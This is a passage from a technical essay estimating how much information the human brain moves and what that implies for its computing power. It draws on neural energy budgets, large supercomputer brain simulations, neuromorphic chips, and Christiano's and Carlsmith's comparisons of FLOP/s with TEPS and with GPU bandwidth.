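The estimate for the rest of the brain is less certain. It has more than three-quarters of the neurons but uses only 56% of the energy, so each neuron uses on average roughly a third as much as one in the cortex. But the cerebellum's many granule cells have only 6.6 mm of fibre each, compared with the 110 mm that Lennie assumes for a cortical neuron. Each spike should therefore use much less energy, so the cortical budget doesn't rule out a high firing rate in the cerebellum. This uncertainty matters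 more for source bits, which depend on the number of neurons, than for synaptic events.

### How much of the energy goes to communication

Levy and Calvert (2020), in *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, divided the cortex's energy use into computation and communication. In their definition, a neuron computes by estimating a hidden quantity from its inputs, and expresses the estimate as the length of the gap between two spikes. The energy for computation is the ATP needed to pump out the ions that excitatory inputs let in during that gap. The energy for communication includes what the neuron uses to maintain the axon's resting voltage, send spikes and recycle the packets that hold neurotransmitter.

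The version published in *PNAS* in 2021 gives 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for communication, a ratio of 35. It assigns another 27% of the cortex's energy to growing and modifying synapses. If these three categories make up the whole budget, the total is about 4.9 watts, the same as the figure derived from Lennie's work. The estimate for computation is half the 0.2 watts in the 2020 preprint, where the ratio was just over 20.

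Using a different definition of communication, Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) had earlier estimated a far more extreme share, 99.998% of the energy, or about 50,000 times as much as computation. They counted the movement of signals from a synapse to the place where spikes begin as communication, which left very little to call computation. They wanted to explain why a neuron seems to use more than 10^8 times the minimum energy that physics allows for its calculation. Assigning almost all the energy to communication makes part of the calculation look nearly optimal.

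*Brain Power*, a commentary on Levy and Calvert's paper in the same journal, defines communication as moving information without transforming it. The optic nerve, for example, carries signals from the eye to the brain unchanged. Computation turns an input into a different output, as when a neuron in the visual cortex signals that it has detected a horizontal bar. Like Levy and Calvert's paper, the commentary counts the currents that excitatory inputs produce as part of the energy used for computation. But when it discusses the older budgets, it describes spikes "and their postsynaptic effects" as communication, and those effects include the same currents.

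Either choice is reasonable, since a receiving cell delivers and combines signals at the same time. Lennie's budget can show how much the choice matters, although Lennie doesn't divide energy use this way. The last two rows of the table count the axon's share of the energy used to maintain the resting voltage as communication. That share is about three-quarters if the energy is proportional to membrane area. Currents and voltage changes in the dendrites and cell body count as computation except where noted in the table.

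| What counts as communication | Communication ÷ computation |
|---|---|
| Spikes in axons, and neurotransmitter release and recycling | 0.7 |
| The same, plus currents at synapses | 15 |
| Spikes in axons, release and recycling, plus axons' resting voltage | 3.5 |
| All of these | about 40 |

Levy and Calvert's ratio is near the top of this range even though they count the currents at synapses as computation, so their assumptions about energy use must also differ from Lennie's. A ratio between communication and computation means little without a definition of the two terms and a detailed list of how much energy each process uses.

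The preprint's model of energy-efficient computation also implies that each neuron produces more than 7 bits of information per second, though only for short periods. At that rate, 19 billion cortical neurons would produce about 1.3 × 10^11 source bits per second, which is within the range in the earlier table. This estimate assumes that neurons are efficient and does not come from recordings of them.

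### Merkle's estimate of signals times distance

Computer scientist Ralph Merkle used energy much earlier to estimate the brain's communication, including how far signals travel. In *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989), he reasoned that the energy needed to send a spike limits the total distance all spikes can travel each second.

In a myelinated axon, a spike jumps between gaps in the insulation about 1 mm apart. Each jump charges and discharges the membrane, which stores charge like a capacitor. Merkle estimated the capacitance of a small gap and the insulated stretch beside it at 9 × 10^-13 farads, and the voltage driving the sodium ions at 0.11 volts. The energy per jump is then:

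½ × 0.11² × 9 × 10^-13 ≈ 5 × 10^-15 joules

Merkle took the brain's power as 25 watts and rounded it down to 10, because much of it isn't used for useful computation. Dividing 10 watts by the energy per jump gives 2 × 10^15 jumps per second, or 2 × 10^15 spike-millimetres per second. To convert this into synaptic operations, he noted that people can recognise an image in about 100 milliseconds, enough time for a signal to pass through at most 100 synapses. If the signal travels about 100 mm in that time, it crosses one synapse per millimetre, so one jump corresponds to about one synaptic operation.

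Merkle presented the result as an upper bound and thought it was unlikely to be wrong by more than a factor of ten. The length of the brain's wiring suggests that it is much too high as an estimate of actual traffic. If spikes travelled the full length of the brain's 850,000 km of axons and dendrites 0.1 to 2 times per second, they would cover 8.5 × 10^10 to 1.7 × 10^12 mm per second. Merkle's bound is about 1,200 to 24,000 times higher.

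Much of the gap comes from the energy needed to move a spike. Most axons within the cortex have no myelin, and Lennie's figures imply that a spike in one of them uses about 7 × 10^-13 joules per millimetre, over 100 times Merkle's estimate. Spikes also have far less than 10 watts available. In Lennie's energy budget, spikes and their effects use about 0.6 watts in the cortex, and most of that goes to synapses and dendrites instead of axons. Merkle's method is still useful because it measures signals and distance together, but it needs modern energy estimates for each type of axon.

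### Cannell's argument about wiring

Jacob Cannell argued in *Brain Efficiency* (2022) that the brain's wiring is close to the physical limit on energy efficiency. He started from the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. He treated a wire as a chain of segments about 1 nanometre long, each of which needs a minimum amount of energy to pass on a bit reliably. At about 1 electronvolt per segment, sending one bit 1 mm takes roughly 10^-13 joules.

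Cannell then assumed that each fibre carries 10 bits per second. With about 10^9 metres of wiring, which is close to the 850,000 km estimated from anatomy, the total is:

10 bits per second × 10^9 m × 10^-10 joules per bit per metre = 1 watt

Cannell's figure falls to about 0.1 watts with weaker signals and more error correction. He concluded that the brain's wiring is within about a factor of ten of the limit for its layout.

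The figure for energy per bit is reasonable for axons. Lennie's figures imply about 7 × 10^-14 joules per bit per millimetre if a spike carries 10 bits, and about 3 × 10^-13 if it carries 2. The dispute is about whether a better wire could use much less energy.

Byrnes (2023), in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, argues that physics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit a given distance. Chips use about 500 millivolts on their wires because transistors need that much to switch, but a signal of about 0.7 millivolts could travel reliably along the wire. Since the energy lost grows with the square of the voltage, wires could in principle use about a million times less energy. Byrnes also rejects the model in which a wire copies a bit from one segment to the next, because in a wire 0.1 mm long the voltage rises everywhere at almost the same time. He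 agrees that building chips that signal at such low voltages would be very hard.

A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* pointed out that a 10-gigabit Ethernet link can send data through 100 metres of copper using 2 to 5 watts at each end. That is 2 to 5 × 10^-15 joules per bit per millimetre, 20 to 50 times less than Cannell's main figure. This counts against a universal limit on wires, but the cable is much thicker than an axon, so it doesn't show that the brain could have used less energy in the same space.

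A commenter on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* raised another objection, asking how the brain could be near the limit when each spike moves thousands of ions and neurotransmitter molecules, all of which the brain then has to pump back. Cannell replied that a synapse stores a weight, multiplies the signal by it and updates it, and that doing this precisely takes many charged particles. This may explain some of the energy that synapses use, but not the energy used by axons, which only pass the signal on.

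Even if Cannell is right about axons, his limit applies to a given wiring layout. An AI with a different layout could need fewer or shorter connections.

### From energy use to a bottleneck

The brain's heavy energy use could be read as a sign that communication is its bottleneck. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, a paper on artificial neural networks, calls communication "the primary energy bottleneck in modern hardware" and cites the brain's white matter and energy use as evidence of similar pressure in biology.

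As with the earlier evolutionary argument, this doesn't follow if evolution balanced communication and computation well, because extra energy would then be equally useful for either. By Levy and Calvert's figures, an extra 0.035 watts is 1% of the energy for communication and 35% of the energy for computation, so if the two are well balanced, a 1% increase in communication would help as much as a 35% increase in computation.

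The ratio shows that communication matters in the sense that halving the energy needed for communication would free 1.75 watts, while halving the energy needed for computation would free only 0.05 watts. Comparing the percentages this way assumes that the brain can increase communication or computation separately. If every computation needs a fixed amount of communication, increasing only one would achieve nothing.

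Much of the energy used for communication also depends little on how much information moves. At 0.16 spikes per second, a cortical neuron in Lennie's budget uses about 3.8 × 10^8 molecules of ATP per second on spikes and 8.6 × 10^8 on maintaining its resting voltage, mostly in its axon. It would use the energy for its resting voltage even if it sent nothing. Doubling its firing rate would double its traffic but raise its combined energy use by only about 30%.

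Links across the brain don't use most of the energy either. White matter makes up about half of the human brain but uses less energy than grey matter, as *Making BREAD* notes, because its myelinated axons have few ion channels. Yu and colleagues found that most of the energy white matter does use goes to processes other than signalling. Levy and Calvert describe the larger part of their budget as "long-distance communication", but it includes axons that stay within the cortex. In a computer, the closest equivalent to much of this traffic is data moving within one chip or between a chip and its memory, not between distant machines.

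Computers also use energy differently from the brain, though on current chips, too, moving data takes far more energy than arithmetic. Cannell estimates that keeping the weights at the synapses and sending only each neuron's output is about 10,000 times more efficient than moving every weight across a chip, because the brain has roughly 10,000 synapses per neuron. A conventional computer running a similar network could therefore be short of bandwidth even if the brain is not.

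Energy may constrain a machine much less than it does a brain. A commenter in the prize discussion pointed out that the electricity for an AI server using 1,000 times as much power as a brain would still cost less per hour than a minimum-wage worker.

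## What large brain simulations had to move

Since the 2000s, researchers have used supercomputers to simulate networks as large as animal brains. These simulations have to send every spike through ordinary memory chips and network links, so they show how much data a conventional computer moves to simulate brain activity and which parts of the hardware slow it down.

### How a simulator delivers a spike

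Simulators divide the neurons of a brain-sized network among thousands of processors. Most advance all the neurons together in steps of 0.1 or 1 millisecond of brain time. Feng, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *OACM*, divide each step into a phase that updates the neurons and a phase that delivers their spikes. In a typical program, delivering a spike involves five operations:

1. A processor updates the voltage of each of its neurons and records a spike for any neuron that passes the threshold.
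2. It looks up which other processors hold targets of that neuron.
3. It adds the neuron's address to a message for each of those processors and sends the messages over the network.
4. Each receiving processor uses the address to find that neuron's synapses in its own memory, then reads their weights, delays and targets.
5. It adds each weight to the target neuron's input at the step when the spike is due to arrive.

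The processors then wait for one another, because a neuron can't safely move on until it has received every earlier spike sent to it.

If a neuron has 2,000 synapses spread over 50 processors, each spike sends up to 50 copies of an address over the network, but the processors must read 2,000 synapses from memory.

### The largest runs

In 2009 Rajagopal Ananthanarayanan, Dharmendra Modha and colleagues at IBM and a partner laboratory simulated 1.6 billion neurons and 8.6 trillion synapses, more than in a cat's cortex. According to Modha (2009), in *Archives for 2009*, the program used 147,456 processors and 144 trillion bytes of memory, or about 17 bytes per synapse. It ran 100 to 1,000 times slower than real time. The team predicted that a human-scale simulation might run in nearly real time in 2019, on a computer with 10^18 FLOP/s and 4 × 10^15 bytes of memory.

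*Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes a later simulation, by a team at Fudan University in Shanghai, with as many neurons as the human brain. It ran 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs). One second of brain time took 65 seconds to simulate when the neurons fired 7 times a second on average, and 119 seconds at 30 times a second. The model had only about 560 synapses per neuron, compared with the 2,100 to 3,700 estimated for the brain.

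The table compares this run with earlier ones, mostly using figures that Lu and colleagues collected. The last column shows how many synaptic events the machine processed per second of real time, calculated as the number of synapses times the firing rate, divided by the slowdown.

| Year | Machine | Neurons | Synapses | Spikes per second | Times slower than real time | Synaptic events per second |
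|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | IBM Blue Gene/P | 1.6 billion | 8.6 trillion | 1 | 643 | 1.3 × 10^10 |
| 2012 | IBM Blue Gene/Q | 65 billion | 16 trillion | 8.1 | 388 | 3.3 × 10^11 |
| 2019 | K computer | 6.0 billion | 24.5 trillion | 4 | 322 | 3.0 × 10^11 |
| 2023 | 14,012 GPUs | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 7 | 65 | 5.1 × 10^12 |
| 2023 | 14,012 GPUs | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 30 | 119 | 1.2 × 10^13 |

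The highest rate is about two-thirds of the low estimate of 1.8 × 10^13 for the brain. That is less than a billion synaptic events per second per GPU, while each of the newer H100s in the Graph500 record traversed about 50 billion edges per second.

The bottom row also shows better performance than the machine would reach at a realistic firing rate. Between the last two rows, the number of spikes rises more than fourfold but the running time less than doubles, so much of the time must go to work the machine does regardless of the number of spikes, such as updating neurons and waiting for other processors. If the trend between 7 and 15 spikes per second continued down to 1, simulating a second of brain time would still take about 55 seconds, and the machine would process only about 9 × 10^11 synaptic events per second.

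In the newest human-scale run, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026, *CerebroSim*) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. (A node is one of the computers that make up a supercomputer.) They don't report how much slower than real time the simulation ran, so it can't be added to the table.

Other teams have focused on the cortex. *Towards brain scale simulations using NEST GPU* (2025) describes a test network of 3.37 billion neurons and 38 trillion synapses, about a quarter of the human cortex, on all 12,000 GPUs reserved on the LEONARDO supercomputer. It had far fewer neurons than the Fudan model but about 11,000 synapses per neuron.

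Reports differ on what has been shown on JUPITER, Europe's first supercomputer to reach 10^18 FLOP/s. Futurism's *Computer Brain* says a team demonstrated that it could run a network with the cortex's 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. Future Timeline (2026) says only that the team's method could support a network of that size. The underlying research appears to be *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025), which puts the largest benchmark networks so far at about 10^9 neurons and 10^13 synapses. The JUPITER figure is therefore best treated as a projection.

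A simulation of the mouse cortex on Fugaku shows how much the level of detail affects speed. University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) describes a model with almost 10 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 brain regions. The human-scale models treat each neuron as a single point, but this one calculates the electrical signals along each neuron's branches. One second of activity took up to 32 seconds to simulate, according to *Fugaku supercomputer powers detailed mouse brain simulation*. The Fudan run at 7 spikes per second had twice that slowdown, but with about 9,000 times as many neurons.

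### How much time the machines spend moving data

Lu and colleagues conclude that memory size, memory access and communication limited their simulation, not computation. Each of their GPUs has a peak speed of about 9 trillion FLOP/s but reached only 2 to 5 billion FLOP/s while adding up incoming spikes, at most 0.05% of the peak. CerebroSim averaged 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s over the whole program, about 1% of its nodes' peak. The mouse simulation reached about 2% of Fugaku's peak.

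These low percentages don't show whether the memory or the network caused them. Feng, Zeng and colleagues write that researchers have long regarded communication and the associated waiting as the most time-consuming part of simulations spread over many machines. But communication's share of the time varies with the program, because a processor can calculate while its messages are in transit, and only communication that outlasts the calculation adds to the running time.

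CerebroSim hides most of its communication in this way. When the team increased the number of nodes from 144 to 18,432 and enlarged the simulated network in proportion, the main part of the program took only about 10% longer. Calculation time rose by no more than about 2%, so most of the increase came from communication. Replacing standard communication software, with the rest of the program unchanged, improved overall performance by 59% to 262%.

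Hiding communication behind calculation gets harder as a simulation approaches real time. To run the same network faster, a team has to spread it over more nodes, which leaves each node with less calculation to do while it waits for messages. CerebroSim's simulation of half a brain maintained 93% efficiency when the team went from 2,304 to 9,216 nodes. At 18,432 nodes, efficiency fell to 71% because the calculation no longer took long enough to cover the communication. A program that spends little time on communication when it runs slowly can therefore still be unable to reach real time.

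### Storage and traffic for a whole brain

An example shows which resource an ideal machine would run out of first. Suppose a simulation has 2 × 10^14 synapses, each neuron fires once a second, and each synapse takes 8 bytes for its weight, delay and target. *Larger GPU-accelerated brain simulations with procedural connectivity* (Knight and Nowotny, 2020) gives 4 bytes as the usual minimum.

- Storage: 2 × 10^14 × 8 = 1.6 × 10^15 bytes, which fills 20,000 GPUs with 80 billion bytes each.
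- Reading: the simulation uses every synapse once a second, so it reads 1.6 × 10^15 bytes per second. At an H100's full bandwidth of 3.35 × 10^12 bytes per second, that takes about 480 GPUs.

A machine large enough to store the synapses could therefore read them about 40 times faster than necessary.

Network traffic depends on how many copies of each spike the program sends. The brain's 86 billion neurons produce 86 billion spikes per second, and each spike needs a 5-byte address. The average neuron has about 2,300 outgoing synapses.

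| How the program sends each spike | Copies per spike | Total bytes per second | Bytes per second for each GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 1 | 4.3 × 10^11 | 22 million |
| To ten GPUs | 10 | 4.3 × 10^12 | 220 million |
| Once to every GPU with a target, neurons placed at random | 2,200 | 9.4 × 10^14 | 47 billion |
| Separately to every target | 2,300 | 1.0 × 10^15 | 50 billion |

The first row counts source bits, and the last row's count is closer to delivered bits, though both include the address. A link in the Fudan cluster carries 25 billion bytes per second, so it could easily handle the traffic in the first two rows but only about half of the traffic in the last two.

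Sending one copy to each GPU saves almost nothing if neurons are placed at random, because a neuron's 2,300 targets are then on about 2,200 different GPUs. It saves more if connected neurons are placed together. In Lu and colleagues' model, about five-sevenths of the connections in the cortex stay within the same 3-millimetre cube of tissue. Each GPU in the example would hold about 4.3 million neurons, enough for several such cubes, so most targets could be on the same GPU as the neuron that fired.

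The last row isn't an upper limit. The standard communication software that the CerebroSim team tested sends every spike to every process, and each process discards the spikes it doesn't need. The full run used 294,912 processes, and the average neuron in the model had about 1,200 synapses, so this method would send about 250 copies of a spike for every synapse that receives it.

Simulations can also reduce the storage they need. Knight and Nowotny avoid storing synapses by regenerating them from a random-number formula each time a neuron fires. Their model of part of a macaque's visual cortex had 24.2 billion synapses and ran on a single GPU, according to NVIDIA. Stored at 4 bytes each, those synapses would take 97 billion bytes, more than even an H100 holds. CerebroSim can use a similar method. In a test on a small part of the brain, that method and a compressed index together cut memory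 use to 22% of the original.

Synapses can be regenerated instead of stored only if the program created them at random and never changes them. CerebroSim leaves out learning. A simulation with learning would probably have to store the changed weights.

### Why real machines do worse

The Fudan run was much slower than its memory bandwidth alone would have allowed. Its GPUs could together read 1.4 × 10^16 bytes per second. They had enough memory for at most 4.7 bytes per synapse, so reading each synapse 7 times a second should have taken about a tenth of a second for each second of brain time. It actually took 65 seconds for each second of brain time. Even if every synapse had required a separate 32-byte read, the memory could have delivered the data in less than a second.

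Lu and colleagues attribute much of the gap between their program's speed and the hardware's limits to scattered data. GPUs reach full bandwidth when they read long, continuous blocks of memory, but only a few neurons fire in any step, and their synapses are in unpredictable places. The processor can store each neuron's synapses together, but it also has to update their targets, which are still spread throughout its memory. CerebroSim reduces the delay by fetching the next synapses before it needs them. This helps only when it fetches a short way ahead, because fetching further brings in synapses that aren't active.

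The processor also has to find the synapses. A common storage format keeps an entry on every processor for every neuron in the brain, including neurons with no targets there. At 8 bytes per entry, an index of 86 billion neurons takes 688 billion bytes, more than the 576 billion bytes of memory in an entire LineShine node. CerebroSim keeps entries on each processor only for neurons that have targets there.

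Time limits make communication harder as well. A simulation with 1-millisecond steps that runs in real time has 1 millisecond to update all the neurons, exchange all the spikes and wait for the slowest processor. In the example with randomly placed neurons, each GPU would have to send a message of about 2,400 bytes to nearly all of the other 20,000 GPUs in every step, or one message every 50 nanoseconds. A message on LineShine takes about 1,070 nanoseconds for a single hop. Many messages can travel at once, so this isn't impossible, but it leaves little time to handle each one. Steps of 0.1 milliseconds would cut both the time available and the size of each message to a tenth.

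Small messages also waste bandwidth. According to the CerebroSim team, network links approach their top speed only with packets of about 4,000 to 8,000 bytes, but their average message was 357 bytes. Such messages would use about 4% of a link's bandwidth if sent separately. The program therefore combines messages going in the same direction and passes them through intermediate nodes, which separate and regroup them.

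This takes longer, but a spike needs time to travel along an axon, so the simulator doesn't have to deliver it immediately. In the CerebroSim model, the delay averages 76 steps. The program sends the most urgent spikes first and uses any spare capacity to send the others early. But some connections have a delay of only one step, which leaves the program almost no time to deliver their spikes.

The processors also have to wait for the slowest one. In one of Lu and colleagues' tests, the slowest GPU took 59% longer than the average. The OACM simulator reduces this waiting by letting processors continue before all the spikes have arrived. If a spike arrives late, the program returns the affected neuron to its earlier state, recalculates it and sends "anti-spikes" to cancel any spikes the neuron should not have sent. On up to 174 nodes, OACM ran a marmoset brain model up to 1.4 times as fast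 as the simulator it was based on.

### Chips built to pass spikes

Neuromorphic chips avoid some of these problems by storing synapses next to the circuits that use them, so mostly spikes have to move. IBM's TrueNorth is an early example. *Compass* (2012) describes it as a network of small cores that run in parallel, in which neurons on one core send spikes to axons on another. The 2012 row in the table of runs is for a simulation of these chips on a conventional supercomputer.

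Hasler and Marr (2013), in *Finding a roadmap to achieve large neuromorphic hardware systems*, calculated how much energy such a machine would need for communication. Sending a signal charges and discharges a wire, and longer wires store more charge. They estimated these costs:

| Distance | Energy per spike |
|---|---|
| Across one chip | 0.12 picojoules |
| To a neighbouring chip | 31 picojoules |
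| Across a circuit board, with an 8-bit address | 2,000 picojoules |

Sending 10^12 spikes per second to a neighbouring chip takes about 30 watts, more than the whole brain uses. One watt would be enough to send only 0.05% of the spikes across a board, and another watt would be enough to send 0.001% to a different board. Hasler and Marr conclude that nearly all communication has to stay local. They also warn against keeping the synapses on a separate memory chip, because just looking up each spike's destination there would use 500 watts.

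Hasler and Marr assumed 10^12 neurons, more than ten times the modern count. At 86 billion spikes per second, sending each spike once to a neighbouring chip would take only 2.7 watts. Long-distance traffic would still be a problem. If each of the 2.4 billion axons that Rosen and Halgren counted between cortical areas carried one spike per second to another board, Hasler and Marr's figures imply a total of about 240 watts. Lower-voltage links or stacked chips would reduce this.

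Current machines follow the same principle. SpiNNaker, designed at the University of Manchester, sends each spike as a small packet containing the address of the neuron that fired. Its routers copy the packet only where the routes to its targets divide, so a single copy can travel most of the way to many targets. Its successor, SpiNNaker2, puts 152 processor cores on each chip, so more of the traffic stays on the chip.

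Intel's Hala Point, announced in 2024, has 1,152 chips and room for 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. Its cores can exchange 3.5 × 10^15 bytes per second in total, but its chips can exchange only 5 × 10^12, about 700 times less. If each neuron fired once per second and each spike took 5 bytes, the lower figure would still allow nearly 900 copies of every spike to travel between chips.

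Storage is the tighter limit. Holding 2 × 10^14 synapses would take about 1,600 of these machines, which would use about 4 million watts at their maximum of 2,600 watts each. *Real-time million-synapse simulation of rat barrel cortex* cites an estimate that the real-time human simulation proposed in 2009 would need about 10 billion watts on conventional supercomputers. Neuromorphic chips may save a lot of energy, but no one has yet built such a machine at the scale of the human brain.

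### Why an AI could need less traffic

An AI could need less traffic than a brain simulation, because much of the simulation's traffic comes from reproducing the brain's particular wiring on hardware with a different layout. Lu and colleagues tested this by building an artificial network in which each small region connected only to two neighbours. It had the same number of neurons and synapses per neuron as their brain model and used the same number of GPUs, but ran much faster. An AI's designers could choose a similarly regular layout, and the program then wouldn't need to attach an address to every signal, because the layout would already determine where each signal came from.

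An AI also doesn't have to send spikes or keep to the brain's timing, so it could use network links more efficiently by exchanging larger blocks of numbers at longer intervals.

The simulations also can't show how much of its traffic the brain needs for its abilities, because none of them has those abilities. Modha stressed that the cat-scale simulation didn't behave like a cat. Anton Arkhipov, a leader of the Fugaku project, told GeekWire that being able to run a model doesn't make it complete or accurate.

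The Fudan team has come closest to testing what a large model can do. They adjusted theirs to match one person's brain scans, then used its activity to predict how that person would rate a set of pictures. The predictions had a correlation of 0.66 with the real ratings, but there were only 16 pictures, and a separate statistical model made the predictions from the simulated activity. A later study, *Imitating and exploring the human brain's resting and task-performing states* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), found that models with more neurons matched the scans more closely. Matching a scan is a much weaker test than performing the task, and even the largest model, with 20 billion neurons, had only about 100 synapses per neuron.

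## Inferring computing power from communication

Simulations reproduce the brain's signals directly. Estimates of those signals can also serve as indirect evidence about the brain's computing power, which nobody knows how to measure. Carlsmith calls this the communication method and sets it out as two premises:

1. The brain's communication profile is X, meaning the amounts of information it can send different distances each second.
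2. If the profile is X, then Y FLOP/s is probably enough to match what the brain can do.

Counts of synaptic events and of traffic at different distances are attempts to estimate how much communication happens inside the brain. Inferring computing power from that estimate requires a rule that links communication to computation. Arithmetic units sit idle when there is too little communication, and moving data is less useful when there is too little arithmetic. A well-designed system should therefore keep the two in some kind of balance, which is the reason to expect such a rule. The three versions of the method differ in how they estimate that balance.

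### The comparison with a single GPU

Christiano compared the brain with Nvidia's V100 GPU, which performs about 10^14 FLOP/s. The V100's memory bandwidth is 10^12 bytes per second, ten times his estimate of the traffic between nearby neurons. Its bandwidth to other hardware is 3 × 10^11 bytes per second, 300 times his estimate of the traffic across the brain.

If two computers are comparable on one measure and nobody can measure the others, the best guess is that they are comparable on the others too. Carlsmith explains that the known measure is evidence of the designer's overall skill, just as a good cheesecake crust is evidence that the baker makes a good filling. Since the brain's communication is no better than the V100's, its computing power probably isn't either, which puts it at 10^14 FLOP/s or less.

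Christiano offered this as a guess for someone who knew nothing else about the brain. Carlsmith points out that we know other things, which should also count. If each of the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses stores about 1 byte, storing all of that data would take roughly 3,000 to 30,000 V100s. At 10^14 FLOP/s each, those chips would perform 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s in total. A V100 also uses 300 watts, while the brain uses 20.

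The table adds the H100, using Nvidia's specifications. The last two columns show how much computing power the brain would have if it had the same ratio of computation to each resource as the chip. Neither Christiano nor Carlsmith makes this calculation in full.

| Resource | V100 | H100 | Brain | Brain's FLOP/s at the V100's ratio | Brain's FLOP/s at the H100's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-distance bytes per second | 3 × 10^11 | 9 × 10^11 | 10^9 | 3 × 10^11 | 10^12 |
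| Short-distance bytes per second | 10^12 | 3.35 × 10^12 | 10^11 | 10^13 | 3 × 10^13 |
| Power (watts) | 300 | 700 | 20 | 7 × 10^12 | 3 × 10^13 |
| Memory (bytes) | 3 × 10^10 | 8 × 10^10 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 | 10^18 to 10^19 |
| FLOP/s | 10^14 | 9.9 × 10^14 | unknown | | |

Under Christiano's original rule, replacing the V100 with the H100 raises the upper limit on the brain's computing power from 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s, even though the brain hasn't changed. Scaling by ratios reduces this problem, but the results then range from 3 × 10^11 to 10^19 FLOP/s. These depend far more on the resource chosen than on the chip, and the argument from the designer's skill gives no reason to prefer one resource to another.

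Another problem with the short-distance comparison is that the brain's figure of 10^11 bytes per second includes each neuron's output only once, as source bits, whereas much of the traffic between a GPU and its memory consists of weights. Based on the TEPS estimate, a program that fetched a 1-byte weight for every synaptic event would move between 1.8 × 10^13 and 6.4 × 10^14 bytes per second, which is 18 to 640 times the V100's memory bandwidth. At the V100's ratio of 100 operations per byte, this traffic implies about 2 × 10^15 to 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

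According to Open Philanthropy's notes, Christiano paired these quantities because he matched the V100's memory to the information stored in the synapses that a neuron's short-distance connections can reach. Ten million neurons with 2,100 to 3,700 synapses each have 2 to 4 × 10^10 synapses, and the V100 holds 3 × 10^10 bytes, so the match is good. But the brain contains about 8,600 groups of that size, and the 10^11 bytes per second is their combined traffic. By memory, one V100 corresponds to one group, and a machine equivalent to the whole brain would need thousands of V100s.

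### The ratio of FLOP/s to TEPS

AI Impacts avoided relying on a single chip by looking at eight leading supercomputers. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* gives the median as 1.9 billion TEPS for every trillion FLOP/s and the mean as 1.7 billion, which works out at 500 to 600 FLOP/s per TEPS. The machines were quite similar, with a standard deviation of about a fifth of the mean. Applying the median ratio to the TEPS estimate for the brain gives:

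- low: 1.8 × 10^13 × 526 ≈ 9.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s
- high: 6.4 × 10^14 × 526 ≈ 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s

Carlsmith rounds this to between 10^16 and 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Even the low end is about ten times the 10^15 FLOP/s that he considers more likely than not to be enough.

Newer machines have different ratios of FLOP/s to TEPS. The machine that set the 2025 Graph500 record used 8,192 H100s to reach 410 trillion TEPS, or 50 billion per chip. An H100's specified peak is 67 trillion FLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic, the kind that supercomputer rankings use, and 989 trillion in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI. That is about 1,300 FLOP/s per TEPS in 64-bit arithmetic and 20,000 in 16-bit.

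Peak speeds overstate what a machine achieves in practice, so the table also includes a version based on measured speed. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) lists Eagle, a supercomputer built from H100s, at a measured 561 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which is 66% of its peak of 847 × 10^15. The rows for Fugaku use its measured speed of 442 × 10^15 FLOP/s, reduced proportionally where the graph search ran on fewer nodes.

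| Machine | FLOP/s per TEPS | Implied FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Median of eight supercomputers | 530 | 9.5 × 10^15 to 3.4 × 10^17 |
| H100 record, 64-bit, at Eagle's efficiency | 890 | 1.6 × 10^16 to 5.7 × 10^17 |
| H100 record, 64-bit peak | 1,300 | 2.4 × 10^16 to 8.6 × 10^17 |
| Fugaku, June 2025 | 2,100 | 3.7 × 10^16 to 1.3 × 10^18 |
| Fugaku, November 2020 | 4,300 | 7.7 × 10^16 to 2.7 × 10^18 |
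| H100 record, 16-bit peak | 20,000 | 3.6 × 10^17 to 1.3 × 10^19 |

The estimate differs by a factor of nearly 40 between the first row and the last. Fugaku's ratio halved in less than five years on the same hardware because engineers improved its graph-search program, and this also halved the estimate of the brain's computing power. The ratio was about 3,000 when the machine scored 139 trillion TEPS on Graph500's list, a score between the two in the table.

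The size of the graph matters even more. The 64-core computer at Hunan University scored 1.845 trillion TEPS on a small graph. If each core performs 16 operations per cycle at 2.5 billion cycles per second, the computer's ratio is only about 1.4 FLOP/s per TEPS. That ratio would put the brain's computing power between 2.5 × 10^13 and 9 × 10^14 FLOP/s. The large machines are a better guide because their graphs are closer to the brain's in size, but they skip many edges that count towards their scores. If the H100 run followed only one edge in 16, counting only those edges would make its ratios 16 times higher than in the table.

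It is also unclear which kind of arithmetic to count. A commenter on AI Impacts's TEPS page suggested that the brain is closer to an 8-bit processor than a 64-bit one. Carlsmith cites an estimate that a synapse stores at least 4.7 bits, which also points towards low precision. But using 16-bit speeds raises the estimate 15-fold because of the H100's design, not because of anything about the brain. Nvidia gave the chip large circuits for multiplying matrices of low-precision numbers, and a graph search hardly uses them. Dividing their peak speed by TEPS therefore counts capacity that the search leaves mostly idle.

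Since the TEPS estimate counts synaptic events, using a ratio of 526 FLOP/s per TEPS means assuming 526 operations per synaptic event. In his main estimates, Carlsmith allows roughly 1 to 100, based on models of what a synapse does. The ratio method replaces those models with a figure taken from supercomputers.

### Christiano's production function

Both versions so far use the balance between communication and computation found in existing machines. Christiano's third approach is to estimate the balance a good designer would choose. Evolution had to divide energy and space between the two, and chip engineers divide energy and chip area. An economist would describe the choice with a production function, a formula for how much output each combination of inputs produces.

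As a starting point, Christiano suggests something like logarithmic returns, under which each doubling of an input adds the same amount of performance. In the simplest case:

performance = log(communication) + log(computation)

Suppose a designer has a fixed budget and spends a share s of it on communication and the rest on computing power. Performance then varies with s as log(s) + log(1 − s), which is highest when s is one half. The prices of communication and computing power affect how much of each the designer gets, but not the best way to split the budget.

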